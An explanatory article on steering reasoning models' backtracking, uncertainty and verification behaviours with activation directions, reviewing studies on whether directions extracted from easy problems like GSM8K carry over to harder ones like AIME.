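# Steering Reasoning-Model Behaviours from Simple Problems to Harder Ones

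## What does steering a reasoning model mean, and why begin with easy problems?

Steering a reasoning model means changing how it reasons by altering its internal state while it writes. Its weights and the user's prompt stay the same. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers; OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. In its chain of thought, the model often switches approaches, expresses doubt, or checks its results. Since 2025, researchers have made these behaviours more or less frequent by adding a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes for each piece of text. They usually obtain the vector from problems whose answers are easy to check. The vector would be far more useful if it also worked on harder mathematics and science.

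### Reasoning traces

The chain of thought that a model writes for one problem is its reasoning trace. Take this problem: a shop sells pens in packs of 6 and packs of 10, and Mia buys 7 packs and has 54 pens; how many of her packs hold 10? An invented and very short trace might run:

> I'll try one pack of 10. The other six packs hold 36, which makes 46, too few. Guessing like this could take a while. Let me start instead from seven packs of 6, which is 42 pens. That leaves 12, and each pack of 10 adds 4, so there are 3 packs of 10. Hmm, I'm not certain that a pack of 10 adds 4 and not 10. It replaces a pack of 6, so 4 is right. I'll check the total: 3 × 10 + 4 × 6 = 54. The answer is 3.

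"Let me start instead" is backtracking, in which the model abandons its current line of reasoning and tries another. The sentence with "Hmm" is an uncertainty expression, and the sum at the end is verification, a check of an answer already reached. Some studies do not separate these behaviours and call them all "reflection".

Ordinary language models do some of this too, but less. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) compared five small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 (trained to reproduce its reasoning) with five ordinary models on 100 varied tasks. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and devoted a larger share of their sentences to backtracking and uncertainty.

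Traces are much longer on mathematics. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, averaged 1,813 tokens (words or fragments of words) on easy grade-school problems and 5,602 on a standard set of harder ones. Much of that length is repetition. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) examined three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. In 84 to 89% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average before stopping.

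The checking can correct errors. In one trace that Vitenko prints, the model calculates a quadrilateral's area as 624, although the problem gives it as 288. The next two paragraphs open with "But" and "Wait", and the model concludes that its coordinates or its use of the area formula must be wrong. It then reaches the correct final answer. The aim of turning reflection down is to remove repeated restatements of an answer while keeping corrections like this one.

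### Adding a direction to the activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and between one layer and the next it holds a vector of 2,048 numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

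Steering interferes with the sum at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation the model has computed, $v$ is the direction (also called a steering vector), $\alpha$ is the strength, and $h'$ is what the remaining layers receive. If $v$ represents backtracking, a positive $\alpha$ makes the words that open a backtrack more likely, and a negative $\alpha$ makes them less likely. The researcher repeats the addition as the model writes, at every token or only at selected ones. Vitenko adds the direction only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3 to 5% of the tokens. The additions don't permanently change the model.

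The method is older than reasoning models. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient" and added it to the model's activations while the model continued unrelated text. When they added a direction for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of the continuations turned to weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

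Venhoff and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour by subtracting the overall average activation from the average activation where the behaviour occurs. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction increased the share of the trace that was backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share.

The number $\alpha$ means different things in different papers. Vitenko scales the direction to length one and multiplies it by the length of the current activation, so the rule becomes $h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert v$, and at $\alpha = 1$ the added vector is as long as the activation. Cheng and colleagues use the unscaled difference between two group averages, so at $\alpha = 1$ the added vector is that difference. Readers can therefore compare values of $\alpha$ within either study but not between them.

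Steering had known limits before anyone applied it to a reasoning model. Braun (2026) reviews them in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*: the effect varies between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of the one intended, high strengths degrade the text, and directions often work poorly in contexts unlike those they came from. A direction derived from school arithmetic may therefore work poorly on competition problems. Braun's own experiments used multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, so they give reason to doubt that steering works reliably on reasoning traces but are not enough to predict whether it does.

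### Why the directions come from easy problems

A steering study needs up to three sets of problems. The researcher computes the direction from the fit set, chooses its strength on the tuning set, and evaluates the direction on the test set. Vitenko's fit set for one of his directions was 297 traces with correct answers, 244 of them on grade-school problems. His tuning set held 400 problems, all but one from the same grade-school source. The test sets ranged in difficulty up to competition mathematics.

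The first two steps take less work on easy problems. To compute a direction, someone has to mark where the behaviour occurs in a trace, usually with another language model as the annotator. Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 traces, none longer than 1,000 tokens, and labelling a trace five times as long costs roughly five times as much. An annotator can mark a backtrack without knowing the right answer, but many related choices require it. Vitenko needed an answer key both to keep only correct traces and to pick the strength that gave the shortest output while accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points on the tuning set.

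The hardest problems may have no answer key, or a wrong one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point out that labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors; on sufficiently specialised physics problems, PhD holders and PhD students get as many as 40% wrong. Judging the reasoning is even harder than judging the answer. On an unsolved problem, even an expert may be unable to tell whether a backtrack left a dead end or abandoned the right path, so a steering direction from easier problems could be the only one available.

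Hase and colleagues asked the corresponding question about training, under the name easy-to-hard generalization: how well does a model do on hard test problems after it has learned only from easy ones? Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data recovers,

$$\frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

where each term is accuracy on the hard test after training on easy data, on hard data, or on none. If those accuracies were 58%, 60% and 50%, the share would be 80%. Across four question-answering datasets they usually found between 70 and 100%. The figure dropped when the gap grew: on college-level science and mathematics it was 74% with training questions from the eighth grade and 57% with questions from the third.

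Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) split each of six datasets into ten bands of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one band and tested them on the others. Gains were largest in neighbouring bands and shrank with distance, and in some cases the model performed worse than before training. These findings don't flatly contradict those of Hase and colleagues, who compared training on easy data with training on hard data, whereas Kordi and colleagues compared training on each band with no training. The training method also matters. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simpler planning problems improved results on more complex ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning.

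These training results don't show whether steering also generalizes from easy problems to hard ones, since steering doesn't train the model. Hase and colleagues suppose that training on easy data works because it draws out knowledge the model already has, in a way that hardly depends on difficulty. Steering may work similarly, since a backtracking direction also amplifies something the model already does. Experiments would still have to test whether backtracking has the same internal form on school and olympiad problems.

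### The tests, and two meanings of "hard"

The same few benchmarks recur in the steering studies. From easiest to hardest for people, the mathematical ones are:

- GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take between two and eleven steps of arithmetic. A typical one asks for the yearly cost of a hired car from the daily distance, the price per mile and a monthly bonus for the driver. The test part has 1,319 problems.
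- MATH, which contains competition-style problems in levels from 1 to 5. Researchers often use a fixed selection of 500 from its test part, MATH-500.
- AMC and AIME, the American Mathematics Competitions and the invitational examination that follows them, and HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Each yields only a few dozen problems a year, so results on them are noisy.

The usual science test is GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions from the larger GPQA collection. Hase and colleagues cite an expert accuracy of at most 72% on GPQA's difficult questions.

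These rankings describe difficulty for humans, which can differ from difficulty for a model, measured by how often that model fails. In Vitenko's runs, Qwen3-1.7B solves 90.3% of the GSM8K test and 91.15% of MATH-500, so MATH-500 is no harder for it by this measure despite being ranked harder, though Vitenko allowed twice as many tokens on MATH-500. The same model solves 50.0% of 128 problems from AMC, AIME and HMMT. The largest model in the study, with 235 billion parameters, solves 83.4% of them.

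Vitenko also sorted GSM8K questions by how often the small model solved them in four attempts. He set aside 997 test questions, all of which the model had solved every time, and it later got 98.92% of them right. The other 322 test questions included all 212 that the model had failed at least once, and it got 63.3% of the 322 right. His tuning set drew equally from four bands, ranging from questions the model had always solved to questions it had never solved, and the model got about 56% of that set right. Although the tuning questions are easy by school grade, the model fails them nearly as often as it fails the competition problems.

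Larger comparisons give similar results. Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 models per dataset. They used a formula from educational testing that sets the probability of a correct answer at $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)})$, where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $\beta$ is the question's difficulty, and fitted both at once. Human measures of difficulty were mostly only weakly related to these estimates. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with $\beta$ at 0.49 on GSM8K and at −0.08 on MATH.

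Models may represent how hard a problem is for humans more clearly than how hard it is for language models. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained simple linear predictors on the activations of 60 models. The best predictor's ranking of AMC problems correlated at 0.88 with difficulty scores based on human success rates. For GSM8K, where the scores were based on language models' success rates, the best correlation was 0.58. Because the two kinds of score cover different sets of problems, some of the gap may come from the problems themselves. Still, a claim that a direction works "from easy to hard" is difficult to interpret without knowing whether difficulty was measured for humans or for models.

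All of these tests, including the hard ones, have answer keys, so they only simulate missing supervision. The researcher sets the hard keys aside while choosing the direction and its strength, then uses them to score the results. Hase and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work, and warn that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones. They also could not rule out that their models had been trained on the test questions, which is a concern with any older public benchmark.

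### Behaviour, strength and accuracy

"The direction transfers" can mean several things, and a study that establishes one of them may leave the others open.

Behavioural transfer means that the direction changes its target behaviour on new, harder problems as it did on easy ones. If subtracting a direction removes most backtracks on GSM8K, it should also remove most of them on AIME. Researchers can count backtracks without an answer key, so they can test for transfer even on problems nobody has solved. Venhoff and colleagues judged their directions by the share of tokens that showed each behaviour.

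A direction tuned on easy problems may still be right for hard ones but need a smaller or larger strength $\alpha$. Vitenko had to choose a separate strength for each model size, between 0.75 and 1.5, and there is no obvious reason why one value should suit every level of difficulty. If a study tunes on easy problems and finds damage on hard ones, the cause could be the strength rather than the direction. Testing several strengths on the hard set can distinguish the two, but choosing the most accurate one uses labels that the experiment is supposed to treat as unavailable.

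Accuracy transfer means that the direction has the same effect on the share of correct answers on harder problems as on easy ones. Behavioural transfer does not guarantee it. In Vitenko's tests, the direction removed nearly as much visible doubt on MATH-500 as on easy GSM8K questions, but the accuracy loss grew with difficulty. Accuracy also depends on the token budget, the largest number of tokens a model may write in a test, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. A direction can therefore lower the score by lengthening traces, even if no step of the reasoning gets worse, or raise it just by shortening them enough for the model to finish.

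## How are directions for backtracking, uncertainty and verification extracted?

The same difference-of-means procedure can extract a direction for backtracking, uncertainty or verification, depending on which passages of the traces the researcher labels. The researcher also chooses the tasks, the labelling method, and the tokens and layers to take activations from. These choices partly determine what the direction represents, and so how likely it is to work on harder problems.

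### Difference of means

Several later studies build on the procedure that Venhoff and colleagues used in their 2025 paper on steering vectors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, first wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, including mathematical logic, scientific reasoning and creative problem solving. Three of DeepSeek's distilled models then answered the tasks with greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token.

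The 1,000-token limit could cut a trace off before the model reached an answer. In one trace in the appendix to Venhoff and colleagues' paper, the model is working out the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. As printed, the trace stops after the model has counted the 22,100 possible hands, before it gives an answer. The model therefore probably rarely checks a finished answer in these data.

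GPT-4o then split each trace into segments and gave each segment one of six labels: initializing (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge, example testing, uncertainty estimation or backtracking. The instructions defined each label in a single line. Backtracking, for instance, means that the model "decides to change its approach". One of the traces deals with a riddle about something that has cities but no houses. GPT-4o marked a backtrack where the model stops looking for a real city and suggests something that displays cities. (The answer is a map.)

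In symbols, the difference of means at a given layer is

$$v = \bar h_{\text{behaviour}} - \bar h_{\text{all}}$$

where the bars denote average activations and "all" means the whole dataset. The subtraction removes whatever the activations have in common regardless of what the model is doing. The overall average includes the backtracking positions too, but this hardly matters. If backtracking takes up a share $f$ of the positions, and every position counts equally, then $v$ is $(1-f)$ times the difference between backtracking and everything else. It is slightly shorter but points the same way.

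Venhoff and colleagues then rescale $v$ to the length of the average activation:

$$\tilde v = \lVert \bar h_{\text{all}} \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, and the average activation is (3, 1) at backtracking positions and (1, 1) overall. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes backtracking. Rescaling this difference to the length of the overall average, $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$, gives the direction (1.41, 0). If the current activation is (1, 2), steering at strength $\alpha = 1$ changes it to (2.41, 2), and steering at $\alpha = -1$ changes it to (−0.41, 2).

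In a real model, the averages differ in thousands of numbers, and not all of these differences concern backtracking. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) point out that models tend to reflect at the harder or more uncertain points of a solution and do routine calculation elsewhere. The difference between the averages can therefore also contain information about the problem's subject or difficulty, which is a particular concern when the direction has to work at a different level of difficulty. To partly correct for this, Zhuang and colleagues run the model on the bare questions, find the four directions along which the resulting activations vary most, and remove these components from the steering direction.

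### Choosing a layer by attribution patching

A model with 32 layers has 32 candidate directions for each behaviour. The most direct way to compare them is activation patching, which means changing the activation at one layer, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for each candidate on each piece of text.

Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient. The researcher runs the model, picks a measure $M$ of its output, and computes how fast $M$ would change if each number in the activation changed slightly. The estimated effect of adding a direction is then

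$$\Delta M \approx \tilde v \cdot \nabla_h M$$

If the gradient in the two-dimensional example were (0.2, 0.5), adding (1.41, 0) would change $M$ by about 0.28. The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every layer. But it assumes that the output changes in proportion to the added vector, which may be inaccurate for a vector as long as a typical activation. The estimates are therefore more useful for ranking layers than for predicting how strongly the model will respond.

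Venhoff and colleagues measured the output change by KL divergence, which is how far one set of next-token probabilities departs from another. They preferred layers with a large estimated effect, except for the earliest layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Those layers also scored highly, but their directions closely resembled the embeddings of individual tokens, which are the vectors the model looks up before the first layer. These directions therefore probably reflected particular words more than a way of reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did not show this pattern.

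The group's follow-up paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), puts the most effective depth from the earlier work at about 37% of the way through the model. In the 32-layer Llama model, that is around layer 12.

### What the test on new tasks measured

Venhoff and colleagues tested four behaviours on 50 new tasks: backtracking, uncertainty estimation, example testing and adding knowledge. The directions mostly differed, though those for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that models often express uncertainty just before they change approach. They still regard the two behaviours as separate mechanisms because their directions had different effects in the steering tests.

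The test did not divide the tasks by difficulty, so it cannot show whether steering weakens on harder ones. It also measured how often a behaviour occurred and did not score the answers. In the card problem, when the researchers subtracted the direction for adding knowledge, the model wrote a much shorter solution in which it chose the third card from "the remaining 27 non-heart cards", although a deck has 39. The annotator labelled that sentence as adding knowledge, so it counted the same as a correct one. A single trace does not show that steering caused the mistake, but the test would have missed such mistakes however common they were.

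The amount of reflection in a trace is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 15,282 traces from 15 models, both reasoning and ordinary, in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026). Reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty three to seven times as often as comparable ordinary models. Among the text-only models, traces that acknowledged uncertainty were 13.9 percentage points less accurate than traces that did not, while traces with a self-correction were 12.4 points more accurate than those without one.

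Hard questions could produce both doubt and wrong answers, so the authors also compared eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the link between uncertainty and accuracy disappeared, but self-correction was still associated with a 27-point advantage in accuracy. None of these comparisons involved steering, so they don't show what adding more of either behaviour would do.

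### Taking activations from before the backtrack

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the backtracking direction in activations from before the model backtracks, because an activation from a sentence that begins with "Wait" may mostly encode that the model has just written "Wait". They had the distilled Llama model answer 300 prompts and asked GPT-4o to find the backtracking sentences. They then computed difference-of-means directions from windows at various distances before those sentences.

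The best window ran from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtrack and usually covered the start of the preceding sentence. Directions from this window raised the share of "wait" and "hmm" in steered traces more than directions from the backtrack itself. They worked best around layer 10, close to the depth Venhoff and colleagues had chosen.

Ward and colleagues then repeated the calculation with activations from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is the reasoning model before it was trained on R1's traces. They took these activations while the base model processed the traces that the reasoning model had generated. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations triggered backtracking words about as well as adding the reasoning model's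 own direction. Neither direction had this effect on the base model.

To check whether random disturbance would produce the same result, the researchers also tried adding noise, adding the average activation, amplifying the current activation, and using directions for deduction or for restating the problem. All had much weaker effects. Adding noise still made the model produce "wait" somewhat more often, so part of the original effect may be a general reaction to disturbance.

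#### The logit lens

The direction might still only make the word "Wait" more probable. Ward and colleagues checked this with the logit lens. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation by an unembedding matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary, to get the logits, the scores that determine the next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies this matrix early, to an activation or direction from a middle layer, to see which tokens' scores it directly raises.

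In the two-dimensional example, the direction (1.41, 0) would add 1.41 to the score of "Wait" if that token's row were (1, 0), and nothing if the row were (0, 1). The base model's layer-10 direction was like the second case, with no significant positive effect on the scores of "wait" and "but". Directions from later layers did raise those scores but were less effective for steering.

The result means that the direction must act through later layers rather than by directly making the word more likely. Those layers turn it into backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model. It is still unclear what the direction represents. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Ward, Lin and colleagues report that they tested whether it represents something like uncertainty and reached no conclusion.

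The backtracking direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. In unsteered traces it is present at many tokens, including some where the model does not backtrack, and it is absent from some backtracks. Steering along it triggers backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones, so Ward and colleagues suspect that the model combines several such signals. If so, the strength needed to trigger a backtrack may depend on how active the other signals already are, and that could differ between easy and hard problems.

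#### Why an earlier cause might carry over better

A direction that promotes "Wait" could appear to transfer perfectly from school problems to olympiad problems because the model would write "Wait" on both, though it might then continue with the same failed approach. A direction that represents an earlier cause of backtracking, such as a sign that the current approach is failing, would leave the later layers to produce whatever change of plan the problem requires. It would be more likely to work on unfamiliar problems, provided that the model represents the cause in the same way there. Ward and colleagues did not test this on harder problems.

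Confidence may be one such cause, because Cheng and colleagues found that a direction computed from a model's stated confidence also changes how likely the model is to backtrack.

Experiments on other behaviours support the distinction between what leads to a behaviour and what accompanies it. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off after each sentence and sampled ten continuations to see how often a behaviour followed. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads an activation, to predict that frequency. Across four models and six behaviours, the probe identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91% of the time. A probe trained only on final answers, where the behaviour was already present or absent, predicted much less well, though the gap narrowed towards the end of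 the trace. The behaviours included refusing requests and siding with the user, so the findings may not apply to reasoning habits such as backtracking.

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the same distilled Llama model as Ward and colleagues. They decomposed its activations into 32,768 learned features, then used a form of attribution patching to select the 50 that most promoted "wait" just before the word appeared and the 50 that most suppressed it. Many of the promoting features, when amplified, soon made the model repeat "wait" over and over. Amplifying the suppressing features had more varied effects on the reasoning, such as sending the model back to an earlier step or making it wrap up.

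They also steered with four features, one at a time, on 100 MATH-500 problems, 81 of which the model had solved without steering. Accuracy was 79 to 84% with the three features from the suppressing group but fell to 61% with the one from the promoting group. All four features made the answers longer. They tested only one promoting feature, so the experiment cannot establish a general difference between the groups, but it shows that steering with a feature linked to "wait" can lower accuracy.

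#### What the base model contributes

Ward and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning traces reuses something the base model already represents. The follow-up by Venhoff and colleagues suggests that how much it reuses depends on the training. They sorted sentences into 5 to 15 categories per model using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into a few recurring components, instead of preset labels. For each category, they trained a direction that pushes the base model towards predicting the reasoning model's next token.

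They then built hybrids in which the base model wrote the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add. For models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and other MATH problems. For distilled models, they closed only 11% of the gap on average, and almost none of it for the two smallest models.

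Ward and colleagues studied a distilled model. Their finding can still hold, since they added the base model's direction to a reasoning model that had learned to use it. But it means a base model may represent something related to backtracking without being able to backtrack usefully. The hybrids' accuracy also cannot replace the score missing from the earlier steering test, because the hybrids were steered base models and their directions were obtained in a different way.

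### Labelling by keyword and by language-model judge

Ward and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the sentences they computed their directions from, but measured the effect of steering by counting keywords. Counting keywords takes little compute, and anyone can do it the same way. To see how far the two methods agree, they compared them on 300 questions of basic logic, geometry and probability.

GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, and 65% of the sentences it labelled as backtracking contained the word. Agreement fell under strong steering. At strength 8, GPT-4o labelled only 48% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking. A keyword count can therefore exaggerate the effect of steering, because some of the extra "waits" do not introduce a change of approach.

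GPT-4o's labels are also imperfect. The authors read the sentences themselves and judged about 83% of those the keyword had flagged to be true backtracks. GPT-4o had labelled some of the disputed sentences as other behaviours, such as uncertainty. Fewer than 2% of all sentences are backtracks, so even occasional mislabelling can affect a large share of the sentences used to extract the direction.

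Longer keyword lists catch more cases but group different behaviours together. *The Value Axis* (2026) counts a whole AIME trace as backtracking if it contains any of thirteen phrases, as 1,584 of its 4,550 traces did. The phrases include "Hmm", which often expresses uncertainty, and "Let me recheck", which indicates verification.

Even the word "wait" has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) locates the point in a trace where the probability of the answer jumps. "Wait" typically opens a reconsideration or an extension of the argument before that point, and tends to introduce a double-check or a restatement after it. A direction computed from every "wait" averages over these uses. If easy problems contain more double-checks and hard ones more changes of plan, a direction from easy problems could mostly represent double-checking even though it is labelled backtracking.

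Zhuang and colleagues examined another problem, that a model may write "wait" at some point almost by chance. They worked with SEAL, a method that uses keywords to separate reflective paragraphs from those that carry out routine steps, then contrasts the two groups. For each of 541 reflective paragraphs, they had the model continue ten times from the text just before it, for up to 128 tokens each time. The behaviour recurred in an average of 16.7% of the continuations, and they classed 93.3% of the paragraphs as unstable, which left about 36.

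They explain why this matters with a simple model of the activation at a reflective paragraph:

$$h_b = z_b\,\delta + \mu + \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the true behavioural direction, $z_b$ is 1 if the model is committed to reflecting at that point and 0 otherwise, $\mu$ depends on the context, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If the context terms cancel in the subtraction, the expected difference of means is $\bar p\,\delta$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of commitment. With $\bar p = 0.167$, only a sixth of the possible signal remains. Rescaling restores the vector's length but enlarges the noise along with the signal. Zhuang and colleagues therefore keep only the paragraphs where at least eight of the ten continuations reproduce the behaviour.

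An unstable paragraph may still be labelled correctly, since the model did reflect there in the original trace. The finding concerns how strongly the model's state at that point favoured reflection. A judge that reads only the finished text cannot determine this, so better labels would not solve the problem.

Language-model judges seem fairly reliable at deciding whether a behaviour occurs in a trace. Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three other judges on 600 MATH-500 traces, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 for self-correction and from 0.71 to 0.79 for uncertainty. In a manual check of 120 traces, GPT-4o's labels matched human judgement in 95.1% of 720 decisions. However, these labels apply to whole traces, and extracting a steering direction depends on finding the right sentence within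 a trace.

### Verification

None of the six labels that Venhoff and colleagues used is specifically for checking an answer the model has already reached. The closest is example testing, in which the model "generates examples to test its current approach". In the riddle trace, GPT-4o gives this label to a sentence where the model considers a city without residential buildings and decides that it doesn't quite fit. This is a kind of checking, but the model is still looking for an answer. If the model recalculated a finished sum, GPT-4o would have to label that as deduction or another of the remaining categories.

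In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model checks its answers in a deliberately simple setting. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on a single puzzle, CountDown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the trained model tries different combinations, writing "(not 28)" after each failure and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20. Because the model always follows this format, the researchers could locate each check exactly without keywords or a judge.

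The researchers took the activations from just before the word "this" or "not" and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell successful attempts from failures. Accuracy usually stayed above 90% after the first few layers. The probe also gave them two directions they could add to the activations, one for "solved" and one for "not solved".

In one example, the model had to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. With the "solved" direction added, it reached 52 and wrote that it had succeeded. The direction changed the outcome of the check without making the model check more often. Two directions related to verification can therefore have quite different effects, and one that makes the model accept its answer could do serious harm on a hard problem. Lee and colleagues call the steering a "tangential experiment" and give only a few examples, in one of which the model declares success and then keeps searching.

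Their main experiments concern attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model found a correct solution, 33 of its 576 heads placed at least 10% of their attention on the target number in the prompt. When those heads were switched off in a test of 300 puzzles, the model almost always failed to recognise correct solutions and kept trying combinations indefinitely. Switching off just three of the 33 had nearly the same effect.

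The mechanism was less concentrated in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model that the researchers taught the puzzle with five worked examples in the prompt. They had to switch off 351 heads, and this usually caused only a partial failure, in which the model first rejected the correct solution, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it.

CountDown also makes checking unusually easy, because the prompt contains the target and the model only has to compare two numbers. AIME problems give no such target, so a model has to check its answer by returning to the problem's conditions, solving it a second way, or drawing on general mathematical knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that similar internal structures support checks that depend on general knowledge, but they did not test this.

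## Do easy and hard problems yield the same direction?

Cheng and colleagues tested this directly by computing one direction from easy problems and another from hard ones, then comparing the two. They used three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: Qwen 3, Olmo 3 Think and a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their easiest set was GSM8K, and the hard mathematical problems included all 30 from AIME 2026. The models got about 95% of GSM8K answers right and 63 to 81% of AIME answers. The researchers also used the mathematics set OMEGA-500, GPQA-Diamond, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge.

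### A direction from stated confidence

Cheng and colleagues started from answer proposals instead of labelled backtracks. An answer proposal is a sentence where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" counts, but "Maybe the answer is 12" is only a guess, and "Let me make sure 12 is correct" only checks an answer. A language-model judge picked out the proposals in up to four traces per problem. By the researchers' own labels, 91% of the sentences it picked in mathematics traces were real proposals, as were 87% in multiple-choice traces.

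At each proposal, they cut off the trace and appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then read the probability the model gave to each digit and took the expected value. If the model gave 7 a probability of 0.25 and 9 a probability of 0.75, its stated confidence would be 8.5.

For each dataset, they split the proposals at the median stated confidence and sampled 100 from each half. The confidence direction is the difference between the two average activations at the last token of the appended question:

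$$v_{\text{conf}} = \bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}}$$

They computed one such direction per dataset at every candidate layer, using 40% of the traces. They used another 20% to choose the layer and strength, and tested on the remaining 40%.

Each dataset has its own median, so a "low-confidence" proposal on GSM8K is low only relative to other GSM8K proposals, and the model may still have been fairly confident. The two directions could therefore represent different parts of the confidence scale, and it would be informative if they matched anyway.

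The confidence question also needs no answer key, so a researcher could compute a direction of this kind directly from unsolved problems.

### How similar the directions are

The cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, does not depend on their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

For the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 1), the numerator is 4 and the denominator is 2 × √5, so the cosine is about 0.89. Many pairs of vectors in two dimensions have a high cosine by chance, but this is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions. The cosine of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This is about 0.02 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions.

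Within each model, the confidence directions from the five datasets had cosine similarities of at least 0.85 with one another, which is too high to be due to chance. GSM8K and AIME problems therefore yield largely the same direction with this extraction method.

Part of the similarity may come from the method. Cheng and colleagues took every activation at the same token of the same appended sentence, just before the model writes a digit, so all five directions would include whatever distinguishes "about to write 9" from "about to write 7". They tested for this by repeating the extraction on AIME with a scale from 1 to 100 and with the words "low", "medium" and "high". The new directions changed the model's 0-to-9 confidence about as well as the original one in the middle and later layers, though they became less effective near the end. The direction is therefore not tied to particular digits.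 It may still represent only how the model answers a question about its confidence, and not everything that makes it doubt a hard solution.

The researchers also tested whether the direction only tracked position in the trace. Models tend to state higher confidence in later proposals, so the high-confidence group contained more late ones. Matching the groups by position shrank the difference in average position by 83%, but the direction computed from the matched groups kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

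### From GSM8K to AIME and back

Cheng and colleagues also steered the model with each direction, which the cosine comparison does not involve. They added or subtracted the direction at the last token of an answer proposal and measured the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word, such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". Adding the confidence direction should lower this probability, and subtracting it should raise it.

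Their formula leaves the direction unscaled, but in these experiments they scaled it to the average length of the activations at that layer. Vitenko similarly scales his to the current activation. The best strength was 1 for nearly every dataset, so tuning on GSM8K would have given the same value as tuning on AIME.

The table gives the change in the probability of a backtracking word, in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is for subtracting the direction and the second for adding it.

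| Model | Tested on | Direction from GSM8K | Direction from AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | AIME | +31.4 / −30.1 | +42.3 / −33.2 |
| Olmo 3 | GSM8K | +30.0 / −10.4 | +40.6 / −10.3 |
| Qwen 3 | AIME | +43.4 / −34.0 | +49.1 / −34.9 |
| Qwen 3 | GSM8K | +45.4 / −13.7 | +46.3 / −14.4 |
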